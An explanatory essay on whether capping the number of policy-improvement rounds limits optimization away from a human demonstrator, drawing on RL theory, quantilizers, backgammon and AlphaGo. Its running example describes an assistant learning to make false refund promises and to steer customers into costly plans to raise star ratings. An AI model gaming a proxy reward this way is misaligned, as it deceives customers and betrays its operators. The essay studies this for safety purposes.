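# Capping the number of improvement rounds as a limit on optimization

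## Improving on a human demonstrator in rounds

Developers often build an AI system by first training it on records of people doing a task until it behaves roughly as they would. Then they improve it in rounds. In each round, they score the actions open to the system and shift its behaviour towards those that score better, and the next round starts from the new behaviour. If the rounds go on without limit, the system moves towards whatever the scoring ranks highest, and scoring rarely captures everything people want. A developer could limit this by fixing the number of rounds in advance. The system would then be somewhat better than the people it copied and, with luck, still behave much as they do.

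Suppose an assistant drafts replies to a shop's customers. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In this example, the policy gives the probability of each possible draft, given the customer's message and any earlier correspondence. The *demonstrator* is the human whose behaviour the assistant starts from, in this case a clerk who has answered the shop's mail for years. A trained imitation that stands in for the clerk is also called the demonstrator.

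Imitation learning usually means choosing the policy that makes the demonstrator's recorded actions most probable, so it copies the demonstrator's bad performances along with the good ones. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) points out that a learner can get more from the same records by picking out the good behaviour and combining good parts of different episodes into a sequence nobody performed. *SOE* (2025), a robotics paper, describes how to build a numbered series of policies for robots that handle objects: fit a policy to expert demonstrations, let the robot explore and gather its own experience, then refine the policy on the enlarged dataset.

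To improve on the human demonstrator, the system needs a *critic*, meaning whatever scores its actions. The critic can be an estimate of future reward, a model of people's preferences, a human judge, or the system itself grading its own work. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay on alternatives to goal-directed AI, the critic is a forecast of how a human called Hugh would rate each action, made by an agent called Arthur.

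Suppose the shop scores its assistant by the stars that customers leave. The stars are the *proxy reward*, the quantity the critic measures. The *true objective* is what the shop's owner wants, which is for customers' problems to be solved honestly and at a cost the shop can afford. Most drafts that do well on one measure also do well on the other, but a draft that promises a refund the shop will never pay may earn five stars today. In a paper announced in *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Jessica Taylor gave a starker example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash.

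### What happens in one round

Replies have consequences that arrive later, so a critic has to look ahead. Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, set out the standard definitions. The *value* of a situation $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the total reward to expect from $s$ onwards if $\pi$ governs every choice:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\big|\; \text{start in } s\,\big]$$

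Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first action, $r_1$ is the reward for the second, and so on. Taking action $a$ in situation $s$ earns a reward of $R(s,a)$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number at least 0 and less than 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a rating ten replies ahead counts about a third as much as one that arrives now. The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ once and following $\pi$ from then on. Subtracting $V$ from $Q$ gives the action's *advantage*, which is positive for actions that beat the policy's average.

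A *round* is one evaluation of the current policy followed by one shift towards better-scored actions. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure as a loop for systems that learn from a fixed set of records. The loop starts with $\pi_0$, an estimate of the demonstrator's policy. It estimates $Q$ for $\pi_0$ from the records, then uses those estimates to produce $\pi_1$, which favours the high-scoring actions. It then stops or repeats with $\pi_1$, depending on $K$, the number of rounds chosen beforehand.

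Suppose a customer writes that a parcel never came, and the clerk has three usual answers.

| Draft | Clerk's probability | $Q$ | Advantage | After a greedy round | After a soft round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologise, offer to trace the parcel | 0.60 | 5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Apologise, send a replacement | 0.30 | 7 | +1.7 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Ask the customer to wait a week | 0.10 | 2 | −3.3 | 0 | 0.05 |

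The clerk's average in this situation is 5.3. A *greedy round* puts all the probability on the best-scored action, so the assistant always sends a replacement. A *soft round* raises the probability of better-scored actions only by a limited amount. The soft round in the table follows the rule in *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus, 2018) that no action's probability may fall below half, or rise above one and a half times, its previous value. If everything after this one reply followed the clerk's old policy, the average would rise to 5.75 with the soft round and to 7 with the greedy one.

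The new policy does not hand over to the clerk after one reply, though. It answers every later message too, and the scores in the table assumed that the clerk would. The *policy improvement theorem* closes this gap. In words: if a new policy's choices score at least as well as the old policy's average in every situation, by the old policy's own action values, then following the new policy all the time is at least as good as following the old one, whatever the starting situation. In symbols, if

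$$\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\, Q^\pi(s,a) \;\ge\; V^\pi(s) \quad \text{for every } s,$$

then $V^{\pi'}(s) \ge V^\pi(s)$ for every $s$. The proof swaps in the new policy one action at a time. Using $\pi'$ for one action and $\pi$ ever after is no worse than using $\pi$ throughout, because that is the assumption. Using $\pi'$ for a second action is no worse again, for the same reason, and so on without end. As Sarafian and colleagues note, the theorem covers soft rounds as well as greedy ones.

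With exact values and finitely many situations and actions, repeated greedy rounds eventually reach an optimal policy. Each round either improves the policy somewhere or finds nothing to improve, in which case the policy is already optimal. No policy can recur while rounds are still making improvements, and greedy rounds can produce only finitely many policies, so the process ends. RL Theory's *Policy Iteration*, a set of lecture notes, proves this and bounds the number of rounds.

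"Optimal" here means optimal for the critic's reward. If the reward is customers' star ratings, the process ends at the policy that collects the most stars. The proof works from any starting policy, so starting with a careful clerk or a careless one leads to the same final value. The demonstrator's habits remain only where they earn the maximum reward or break a tie.

### Why one round looked attractive

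The clerk's records show what happened after the clerk's replies, so they are good evidence about $Q$ for the clerk's policy but much poorer evidence about $\pi_1$, which nobody has ever followed. A single round needs only the clerk's $Q$, but every later round requires estimating $Q$ for a policy that left no records. Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that problems start in these later rounds because the critic makes errors, the next policy moves towards actions whose value the critic has overestimated, and reusing the same data carries the errors forward.

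They compared one round of improvement with several on D4RL, a collection of simulated control tasks with fixed datasets. When a one-legged robot had to learn to hop from medium-quality data, one round scored 83.3 and several full rounds of the same method scored 53.0. Random data could reverse the result. A simulated running robot trained on such data scored 6.9 after one round and 13.7 after several. They recommend a single round when the demonstrator is already fairly good but has tried only a narrow range of actions, which is a fair description of most skilled people. However, these findings concern only performance. The simulator's reward was also the true objective, so the experiments could not show a system scoring well while doing something its designers would have strongly opposed.

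AI safety researchers arrived at a similar idea for different reasons. A pure imitator does about as well as a person would, and no better, while a full optimizer may find the false refund. Taylor's *quantilizer* is a compromise that picks at random from the better-scoring part of a range of human-like actions, instead of searching for the best action.

Steve Byrnes works through a variant with numbers in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. Suppose a person's plans for the next hour lead to some irreversible disaster at most 1% of the time. The system draws five plans from its model of that person and carries out the one it scores highest. Even if it gives disastrous plans the highest scores, the risk is at most 5%, because it can choose a disastrous plan only if one is among the five. In the remaining cases, the system probably does better than the person would have. This is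 a soft round. Brandfonbrener and colleagues do nearly the same thing purely to get better results, drawing several actions from the imitated policy and keeping the one with the highest score.

A second round draws the five plans from the improved policy instead of from the person, which raises the ceiling on the risk to 25%. A third round raises it to 125%, so it no longer limits the risk. The scheme described in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* avoids this by returning to the human's own policy each hour. A commenter on the post raised a related worry about selecting again at every small action, since selecting once over a long plan would be milder. The commenter accepted that a slightly "lucky" imitation of a human is safe, but thought that stronger optimization could produce an unaligned system that picks "human-like behaviors that serve its purposes".

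Further rounds also change what the scores mean. In the first round, the critic rates each draft as if the clerk will handle the rest of the correspondence. A draft that promises a phone call tomorrow scores badly if the clerk tends to forget such calls. Once a round has produced a policy that does make the calls, the promise scores better, and the next round can learn to make it. This improvement is welcome, but a scheme for misleading customers over several messages can develop in the same way, with each part gaining value once the others are in place.

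A single round is still not safe by itself, because the false refund takes only one draft. David Lindner made a similar point in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2025) about MONA, a training method in which a human's forward-looking approval replaces rewards from later actions. The method removes the incentive to plan over many actions, for example to tamper with the reward signal, but the agent can still seek approval "via bad means" within one action.

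Ordinary errors in the critic can also spoil a single round. Sarafian and colleagues show that the error in an action's estimated $Q$ grows as the demonstrator takes that action less often, in proportion to one over the square root of its frequency. Other things equal, the shop's critic is about 2.4 times as uncertain about asking the customer to wait as about offering to trace the parcel. In Sarafian and colleagues' two-action test case, when the demonstrator already favoured the better action, a greedy round on noisy estimates could produce a worse policy than the demonstrator's. More rounds don't reliably remove these errors. Metelli and colleagues report that, with approximate values, policies tend to improve fast in the early rounds and then stall or oscillate.

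### What a cap counts

Training has three nested levels of repetition. The smallest is the *gradient step*, a small adjustment to the numbers inside a neural network. Many gradient steps make up a round, and one or more rounds make up a training run. The level above the run is the *model generation*, in which a developer finishes one model and uses it as the demonstrator or critic for its successor. An example is iterated amplification, a proposal in which people work with each model to train the next.

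The levels differ enormously in scale. In the one-round methods of Brandfonbrener and colleagues that train a new policy network, the single round consists of 500,000 gradient steps to fit the imitation, 2 million to fit $Q$ and 100,000 to fit the improved policy. In the "iterative" methods they compare these with, one iteration is a single gradient step for the critic and one for the policy. A limit of a thousand iterations could therefore mean a thousand complete re-evaluations or barely the start of one. Rounds also add up across generations of models. If every training run keeps to three rounds but each model starts from the last, the fifth model is fifteen rounds away from the clerk.

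The literature uses both "step" and "iteration" loosely. "Step" can mean a gradient step, a whole round, or a single action. In the "multi-step greedy" improvements that Metelli and colleagues mention, the number of steps is how far ahead a single improvement looks. In DAgger, a method that *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, each iteration lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner got into, and trains on the answers. More DAgger iterations bring a policy closer to its demonstrator, while more rounds of improvement can take it further away.

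A *cap* is a number of rounds fixed in advance, after which improvement stops. A *stopping rule* is a test that developers apply between rounds to decide whether to continue. RL Theory has a small example of each. Someone computing an optimal policy can stop the first time a round leaves the policy unchanged, or can run as many rounds as the theorem requires, which may waste effort. The test takes little compute but can fail, because if two actions tie, the policy may keep flipping between them forever. A fixed number of rounds avoids that problem, but it does not depend on anything that happens during the rounds.

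Both of those methods are meant to reach the optimum. A safety cap is meant to stop the process well short of it, and the policy improvement theorem doesn't identify where to stop. The question is whether a particular number of rounds corresponds to something that matters, such as a guarantee about how much more often the assistant will do things the clerk almost never did, or is just an arbitrary point on the path towards the critic's optimum. If it is arbitrary, whether it is safe depends on how large the rounds are and how good the critic is.

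## How far a fixed number of greedy rounds can go

Greedy rounds with exact values are the easiest case to analyse, because nothing restrains the policy's movement and the critic predicts reward without error. If a cap on rounds limits optimization by itself, it should be possible to state the limit in this case. But the available proofs show only that after $k$ greedy rounds the policy has improved on the demonstrator by at least a certain amount, as measured by the critic, and it may have improved by far more.

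### The guaranteed minimum

Suppose the shop's assistant makes the best possible plan for its next three messages, allowing for the customer's possible replies, and then hands the correspondence back to the clerk. This is a three-step *lookahead* with the demonstrator's values at the end. Three greedy rounds produce a policy at least as good as this in every situation.

To state this for any number of rounds, let $T$ be the operation that turns one set of values into another by adding a single best choice at the front:

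$$(TV)(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

Here $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from situation $s$ to situation $s'$. Applying $T$ to the clerk's values $k$ times gives the value of the best $k$ actions followed by the clerk. The guarantee is

$$V^{\pi_k}(s) \;\ge\; (T^k V^{\pi_0})(s) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

The proof builds on the policy improvement theorem. In the first round, $\pi_1$ chooses the actions that would earn $TV^{\pi_0}$ if the clerk took over afterwards. Letting $\pi_1$ continue is at least as good as handing over to the clerk, so $V^{\pi_1} \ge TV^{\pi_0}$. By the same argument, the second round gives $V^{\pi_2} \ge TV^{\pi_1}$. Raising the inputs to $T$ can't lower its outputs, so $TV^{\pi_1} \ge T^2V^{\pi_0}$. Each further round adds another step of lookahead to the lower bound.

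A second guarantee follows from the first. Let $V^*$ be the value of the critic's optimal policy. One possible plan is to follow the optimal policy for $k$ actions and then hand over to the clerk. Compared with following the optimal policy throughout, this loses reward only after $k$ actions, when the discount has already shrunk any loss by a factor of $\gamma^k$. The $k$-step lookahead is at least as good as this plan, so

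$$\max_s \big[V^*(s) - V^{\pi_k}(s)\big] \;\le\; \gamma^k \max_s \big[V^*(s) - V^{\pi_0}(s)\big].$$

When $\gamma$ is 0.9, one round closes at least 10% of the largest gap between the clerk and the optimum, five rounds close at least 41%, and 22 rounds close at least 90%. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, closing 90% of the gap may take 230 rounds.

Neither guarantee sets a maximum on the value after $k$ rounds. The first is a lower bound, so a cap of three rounds does not limit the assistant to planning three messages ahead or rule out a scheme that takes four. The only upper limit is the critic's optimum, and a policy can reach it in the first round.

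### When one round is enough

If each customer writes once and the shop's reply ends the exchange, no later behaviour can affect a draft's score, so the action values are the same under every policy. One greedy round therefore reaches the critic's optimum, and a cap of one round produces the same assistant as a cap of a thousand.

Whether a task is a single decision depends partly on how the developer divides it up. If each word is an action, writing a reply takes a long series of decisions, and $k$ rounds guarantee only $k$ words of lookahead. If the whole reply is one action, one greedy round that compares every possible reply finds the one with the highest score. How much a cap of three rounds limits optimization therefore depends on how much behaviour counts as one action.

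### When nothing seems to happen until the fifth round

The opposite case is a chain of five situations, each a message in a correspondence with a customer. At each message the assistant can stop, which settles the customer's question, earns a reward of 1 and ends the correspondence. At the first four messages it can instead continue to the next, which earns no immediate reward. At the fifth it can instead collect by signing the customer up for an expensive service plan, which earns 10 and also ends the correspondence. The clerk always stops. The discount factor is 0.9.

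The first round's scores are calculated as if the clerk handles whatever follows. At message 5, collecting earns 10 and stopping earns 1, so the policy changes there. At message 4, going on leads to a message where the clerk would stop and earn 1, which is worth only 0.9 after discounting, so stopping still scores higher, as it does at messages 1 to 3. In the second round, the critic's scores reflect the new behaviour at message 5, so going on from message 4 is now worth 9 and the policy changes there too. Each round changes the policy at one more message, counting back from the end.

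| Rounds completed | Value at message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 | Message 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 6.561 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

Every correspondence begins at message 1. Through four rounds, the assistant answers the question and stops, as the clerk would, and its value at the start stays at 1. After the fifth round, it leads every customer through all five messages to the service plan, and the value rises to 6.561. The second guarantee holds throughout. The largest gap to the optimum anywhere in the chain starts at 9 and falls over the first four rounds to 8, 7.1, 6.29 and 5.561, slightly below the guarantee's limits of 8.1, 7.29, 6.561 and 5.905, before the fifth round removes it.

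A developer who watched only real correspondence would have four rounds of evidence that the procedure was harmless, but that evidence would not help predict the fifth. Even a large payoff would give no warning. If the payoff for collecting were 10,000, the first four rounds would look the same from message 1, and the fifth would raise the value there to 6,561. The warning signs appear only in situations that the assistant never reaches. A tester who started a conversation at message 5 would see the change after one round, but would have to know to start there.

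A cap of four would have prevented the scheme, but only because the chain had five messages, and a developer has no general way of knowing how long the shortest harmful chain is. The number of rounds needed to build the scheme also depends on the demonstrator. The original chain was delayed entirely by the clerk's consistent good habits. Suppose the clerk instead tossed a coin at every message, stopping half the time and otherwise going on or, at message 5, collecting. The expected value under this policy would be 5.5 at message 5 and about 2.98, 1.84 and 1.33 at messages 4, 3 and 2. Going on from message 1 would then be worth about 1.19, compared with 1 for stopping. Continuing would also be worth more than stopping at every later message, so a single greedy round would produce the whole five-message scheme.

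The chain is an extreme case in that it assumes exact values for messages 2 to 5, which the clerk's records never cover. A developer would need something like a good simulator of customers to get them.

### The worst case and the usual case

Progress can stay this slow for any number of rounds. For any $n$, Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023), in *Optimal Convergence Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, construct a problem with $2n+1$ situations in which, for every $k$ below $n$, the largest gap after $k$ rounds is at least $\gamma^k/2$ times the original gap. Apart from the factor of one half, this matches the guaranteed minimum progress, so nobody can prove a much faster general rate for those rounds.

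Their problem is also a chain. The agent can walk towards a situation that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, or leave by a side exit that gives slightly more than $\gamma$ times the value of the walk. The starting policy nearly always takes the exit. Walking on looks better only after the policy has changed in the next situation, so the change spreads by at most one situation per round. Johnson and colleagues show that the result applies to any method that raises the probability of the action that currently scores best in each round, so it covers many soft rounds as well as greedy ones. The result can't hold indefinitely, because the number of greedy rounds needed to reach the exact optimum grows at most in proportion to the number of situations.

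This result shows that improvement can be slow on specially built problems, but it gives someone choosing a cap no reason to expect slow improvement on any particular task. Ordinary problems often need very few rounds. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Dynamic Programming*, from their textbook on reinforcement learning, says that repeated greedy rounds often reach the optimum in "surprisingly few iterations". One of their examples is a car rental business whose manager decides how many cars to move between two sites overnight. In another, an agent has to cross a small grid to an exit. The starting policy moves at random, and one greedy round is enough to produce the shortest route from every square. A random walker can reach the exit from any square, so its values already indicate which moves lead there, much as the coin-tossing clerk's values do in the chain.

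### One round in backgammon

Games provide the best evidence about what improvement rounds can achieve in large problems. The rules define winning exactly, so the proxy reward and the true objective are the same, and a program can simulate as many games as its developers have the compute to run. Its values are still estimates, but they estimate performance on the true objective.

Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, measured the effect of a single round in backgammon. Their program improved the choices of an existing player, which they called the base player, during the game. For each legal move, it played the game out many times with random dice, using the base player's choices for both sides, and averaged the results, a procedure backgammon players call a rollout. It then made the move with the best average. Each average estimates $Q$ for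 the base player's policy, so picking the highest one is a greedy round.

Several of the base players were simple neural networks that Tesauro had trained on expert data. Their opponent was TD-Gammon, an earlier program of Tesauro's that, at the setting used in these matches, played at what Tesauro and Galperin describe as a strong advanced level. The weakest network, at about the level of a human beginner, lost an average of 0.65 points per game to TD-Gammon. After one round it lost only 0.02, which made it roughly TD-Gammon's equal. A better network went from losing 0.32 points per game to winning 0.04.

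They also compared the players on about 800 test positions. The table gives the average points each player lost per move by not choosing the best move, as estimated from extensive TD-Gammon rollouts.

| Base player | Loss before | Loss after one round | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 |
| Simple network, weakened with noise | 0.0665 | 0.0175 | 3.8 |
| The same network without noise | 0.040 | 0.0124 | 3.2 |
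| Simple network with extra features | 0.0291 | 0.0075 | 3.9 |
| Small multi-layer network | 0.0152 | 0.0032 | 4.8 |
| TD-Gammon | 0.0120 | 0.0018 | 6.6 |

For the two strongest players, the program simulated only 7 or 11 moves ahead and then used the network's own estimate of the position. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006 points per move on this test, so one round may have taken the small multi-layer network from below the best humans to above them. The two researchers were more suspicious of the TD-Gammon figure, because the same network had produced the data for grading the moves.

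A cap of one round would thus have allowed a player worse than a beginner if the starting policy was random, or one that may have been superhuman if the starting policy was already strong. Stronger base players tended to improve by larger factors, which counts against the hope that a few rounds will change little if they start from a skilled demonstrator. The size of the gains surprised Tesauro and Galperin, who point out that in theory a round brings some improvement, but with "no guarantees on how much improvement one can expect".

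They stopped at one round largely because a second would have taken too much computation. Choosing a single move already took about a million decisions by the base player, even though the program discarded unpromising moves early. If the improved player had been the base player in a second round of rollouts, each of those decisions would have taken about a million more.

### Repeated rounds in Hex and Go

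A developer can avoid this by training a fast network to imitate the improved player, then starting the next round from that network. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) calls this Expert Iteration and tests it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The "expert" is a search program that simulates possible continuations from the current position, and the "apprentice" is a network that learns to copy the expert's choices. The new apprentice then guides the expert's next search towards promising moves.

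Anthony and colleagues' first expert used 10,000 simulations per move and no learned knowledge. Without any search, the apprentice trained on its choices played about as well as the expert, winning 87 of their 162 games. When the apprentice guided the search, the new expert won 97% of its games against the original. The network made each search take about twice as long, but the extra time does not explain the gain, since doubling the original expert's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56%.

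Play kept improving in later rounds. Apprentices from late in training comfortably beat experts from earlier in training, even though the apprentices did no search. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009, when both used 10,000 simulations per move. It still won 59.3% when MoHex used ten times as many. According to Anthony and colleagues, the training curves had not levelled off, so the final program was still some way short of the method's limit.

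A round of this kind does more than the greedy round in the theorems, because the search compares sequences of moves. Metelli and colleagues cite a result that planning further ahead in each round reduces the number of rounds needed to reach the optimum. In the five-message chain, planning five messages ahead would find the service plan in the first round. A cap on the number of rounds would also have to specify how much search each round may use.

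AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, began with imitation. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from human games until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time. They then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself, improving it through many small gradient steps instead of greedy rounds. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the imitator. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, compared with 11% for the best previous network trained only on human moves.

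They then trained a second network to predict who would win when the improved network played itself, and built a search that used both. The complete program won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and a larger version beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. The original imitator was better than the improved network at suggesting moves to the search. Silver, Huang and colleagues thought this was because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one.

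The version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 repeated part of this process. DeepMind trained its position-evaluating network several times on games that AlphaGo played with search. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used repetition throughout and no human games. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, it started with random moves. In each iteration, the best player so far played 25,000 games against itself, simulating 1,600 continuations before each move. Meanwhile, training adjusted the network to match the search's choices and predict the winners. A new network replaced the best player only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games.

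Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that each iteration improved the program "by a small amount". After 3 hours, the program concentrated on capturing stones, as a human beginner might. By 19 hours, its games showed a basic grasp of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol at 36 hours and beat that version 100–0 after 72 hours. By then it had played 4.9 million games against itself, or about 200 batches of 25,000. At a steady pace, a cap of 8 batches would have produced the program that played like a beginner, and a cap of 100 would have produced one stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol. A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, which had won 60–0 online against top professionals, by 89 games to 11.

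Part of AlphaGo Zero's play became more like human play before moving away from it. At 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was also common among professionals, but it later favoured a previously unknown variation. This is only one feature of the game, but it shows that a resemblance to human play may not last as training continues. AlphaGo Zero also learned skills in a different order from people. Human players learn early about "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later. A tester who judged it a beginner by its weakness at ladders would have badly underestimated the rest of its play.

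A trained system can still improve its play by searching when it is used. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated the final AlphaGo Zero network on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. When the network played its most probable move without searching, it scored 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan Hui. With 5 seconds of search per move, it scored 5,185, higher than any other program they tested. They describe this search as a powerful way of improving a policy, so using it amounts to at least one more round, which a cap on training rounds alone would not count.

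## Step size and the number of rounds taken together

A developer can make a soft round as large or as small as they like, whereas a greedy round has no adjustable size. A cap on soft rounds therefore sets no definite limit until the developer also fixes the step size. For one widely used kind of soft round, if the critic's scores stay the same throughout, the final policy depends only on the step size multiplied by the number of rounds.

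### Only the product matters

This kind of soft round multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s) = \frac{\pi_t(a|s)\, e^{\eta Q(s,a)}}{Z_t(s)}$$

Here $\eta$ (eta) is the step size, and $Z_t(s)$ is the number that makes the probabilities in situation $s$ add up to 1. In *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, Xiao (2022) analyses a family of updates that includes this one, and notes that this update is identical to the natural policy gradient, an established reinforcement learning method.

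Each round is a compromise between scoring well and staying put. The new policy is the one that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_t(a|s)}.$$

The *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in units called nats. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy favours actions that were rare under the old one. A larger $\eta$ lowers the penalty on each nat of movement.

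Now run $T$ rounds with the same $Q$. ($T$ is a number of rounds here, not the lookahead operation used earlier.) Every round multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta Q}$ again, and the $Z$ terms only rescale the total, so

$$\pi_T(a|s) = \frac{\pi_0(a|s)\, e^{\eta T Q(s,a)}}{Z(s)}.$$

A developer could have reached this policy in one go, by maximizing the critic's score with a penalty on distance from the original demonstrator. To see this, substitute the formula for $\pi_T$ into the definition of KL divergence. For any policy $\pi$,

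$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q] - \frac{1}{\eta T}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \frac{1}{\eta T}\log Z - \frac{1}{\eta T}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T).$$

The $\log Z$ term does not depend on $\pi$, and KL divergence is never negative, so the left-hand side is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi_T$. Running $T$ rounds of size $\eta$ is therefore the same as imposing a penalty of $1/(\eta T)$ points of score for each nat of distance from the demonstrator. Doubling either the number of rounds or the step size halves the penalty.

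Suppose a customer's message allows two replies. The clerk gives an honest answer 99% of the time and promises a refund the shop will never pay 1% of the time. Call the false promise B, and suppose the critic scores it one point higher than the honest answer. Each round multiplies the odds of B by $e^\eta$. The table shows B's probability.

| Step size | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 50 rounds |
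|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.996 | over 0.9999 |
| 5 | 0.60 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 |

One round at $\eta = 5$ gives the same policy as five rounds at $\eta = 1$ or fifty at $\eta = 0.1$. Under a cap of five rounds, at the smallest step size the false promise stays almost as rare as it was before the first round, while at the largest it becomes nearly certain.

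With $\eta$ at 1, the policy is 0.33 nats from the clerk's after three rounds, 2.09 after five and 4.56 after ten. The distance can't exceed 4.61, which a policy that always promises the refund would reach. B reaches even odds after about 4.6 rounds. If the clerk had made the false promise once in a million replies instead of once in a hundred, even odds would take about 13.8 rounds, only three times as many, because the odds grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

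The units of the score also matter. If the shop rescales its ratings from five points to fifty, every gap between actions becomes ten times larger, and one round has the same effect as ten did before. Some rules avoid this by limiting the change in probability directly. The rule from Sarafian and colleagues lets no probability rise above one and a half times its previous value in a round. Under it, B could reach at most 7.6% after five rounds and 58% after ten, whatever the gap in scores. Even then, how much a cap on rounds limits the change depends on the factor of one and a half.

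### When the critic scores each new policy

When the critic re-evaluates the policy before each round, the scores change, and their sum replaces $TQ$ in the formula:

$$\pi_T(a|s) \propto \pi_0(a|s)\, \exp\Big(\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)\Big).$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1". Two schedules with the same product can now end in different places. Take the last two messages of the service-plan chain, but let the clerk go on from message 4, or collect at message 5, 1% of the time instead of never. (The change is necessary because this kind of round cannot revive an action with zero probability. Xiao likewise assumes a starting policy that gives every action some chance.)

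At message 5, collecting scores 10 and stopping scores 1. At message 4, stopping scores 1 and going on scores 0.981, because the clerk would almost always stop at the next message. One round with $\eta = 2$ uses these scores and leaves the chance of going on from message 4 just under 1%. Two rounds with $\eta = 1$ have the same product of step size and number of rounds. After the first round, the assistant collects at message 5 nearly 99% of the time, which raises the score for going on from message 4 to 8.9. The second round uses this new score and raises the chance of going on to 96%.

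More rounds therefore do something that a larger step cannot: they let changes in later behaviour alter the scores of earlier actions. Xiao's bound on the remaining gap to the optimum separates the two effects. For rewards between 0 and 1, after $k$ rounds of constant size, the average gap over starting situations satisfies

$$V^* - V^{\pi_k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{k+1}\left(\frac{D_0}{\eta(1-\gamma)} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right).$$

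$D_0$ is the KL divergence from the optimal policy to the starting one, averaged over the situations the optimal policy visits. If the demonstrator takes the optimal action 1% of the time everywhere, $D_0$ is about 4.6. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the terms in brackets are $46/\eta$ and 100. A huge step size makes the first term negligible, but only more rounds reduce the contribution of the second. *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound of the same form for a related algorithm. One of its terms shrinks as the product of the step size and the number of rounds grows, and the other shrinks only as the number of rounds grows.

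Like the guarantees for greedy rounds, Xiao's bound establishes only a minimum amount of progress, and that minimum is very small at first. Values in this example cannot exceed 10, and the bound stays at or above 10 through the ninth round at any step size.

Xiao also shows that a soft round becomes a greedy round as the step size grows without limit. If the starting policy gives every action some chance, the odds of the best-scored action against each worse one go to infinity. Repeating greedy rounds is classical policy iteration. With fixed scores, one greedy round reaches the result that small soft rounds would approach only with unlimited repetition.

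Ordinary optimization methods usually become unstable if their steps are too large. Xiao found no such upper limit here when the values are exact, and Xiao's faster guarantee uses a step size that grows by a factor of $1/\gamma$ each round. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and a first step of 1, the tenth step is about 2.6, and ten rounds against fixed scores have the same effect as nearly 17 rounds of size 1. By round 22, the step sizes add up to about 82. Anyone capping such a schedule would have to add up the step sizes, because later rounds count for much more than early ones.

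### Early stopping as a penalty

Statisticians know a similar relationship from *early stopping*, which means halting a fitting procedure before it finishes. Least-squares regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, with weights chosen to make the squared errors small. Gradient descent can start with every weight at zero and improve them a little at a time. *Ridge regression* instead finds the best weights directly, but adds a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, to keep them small.

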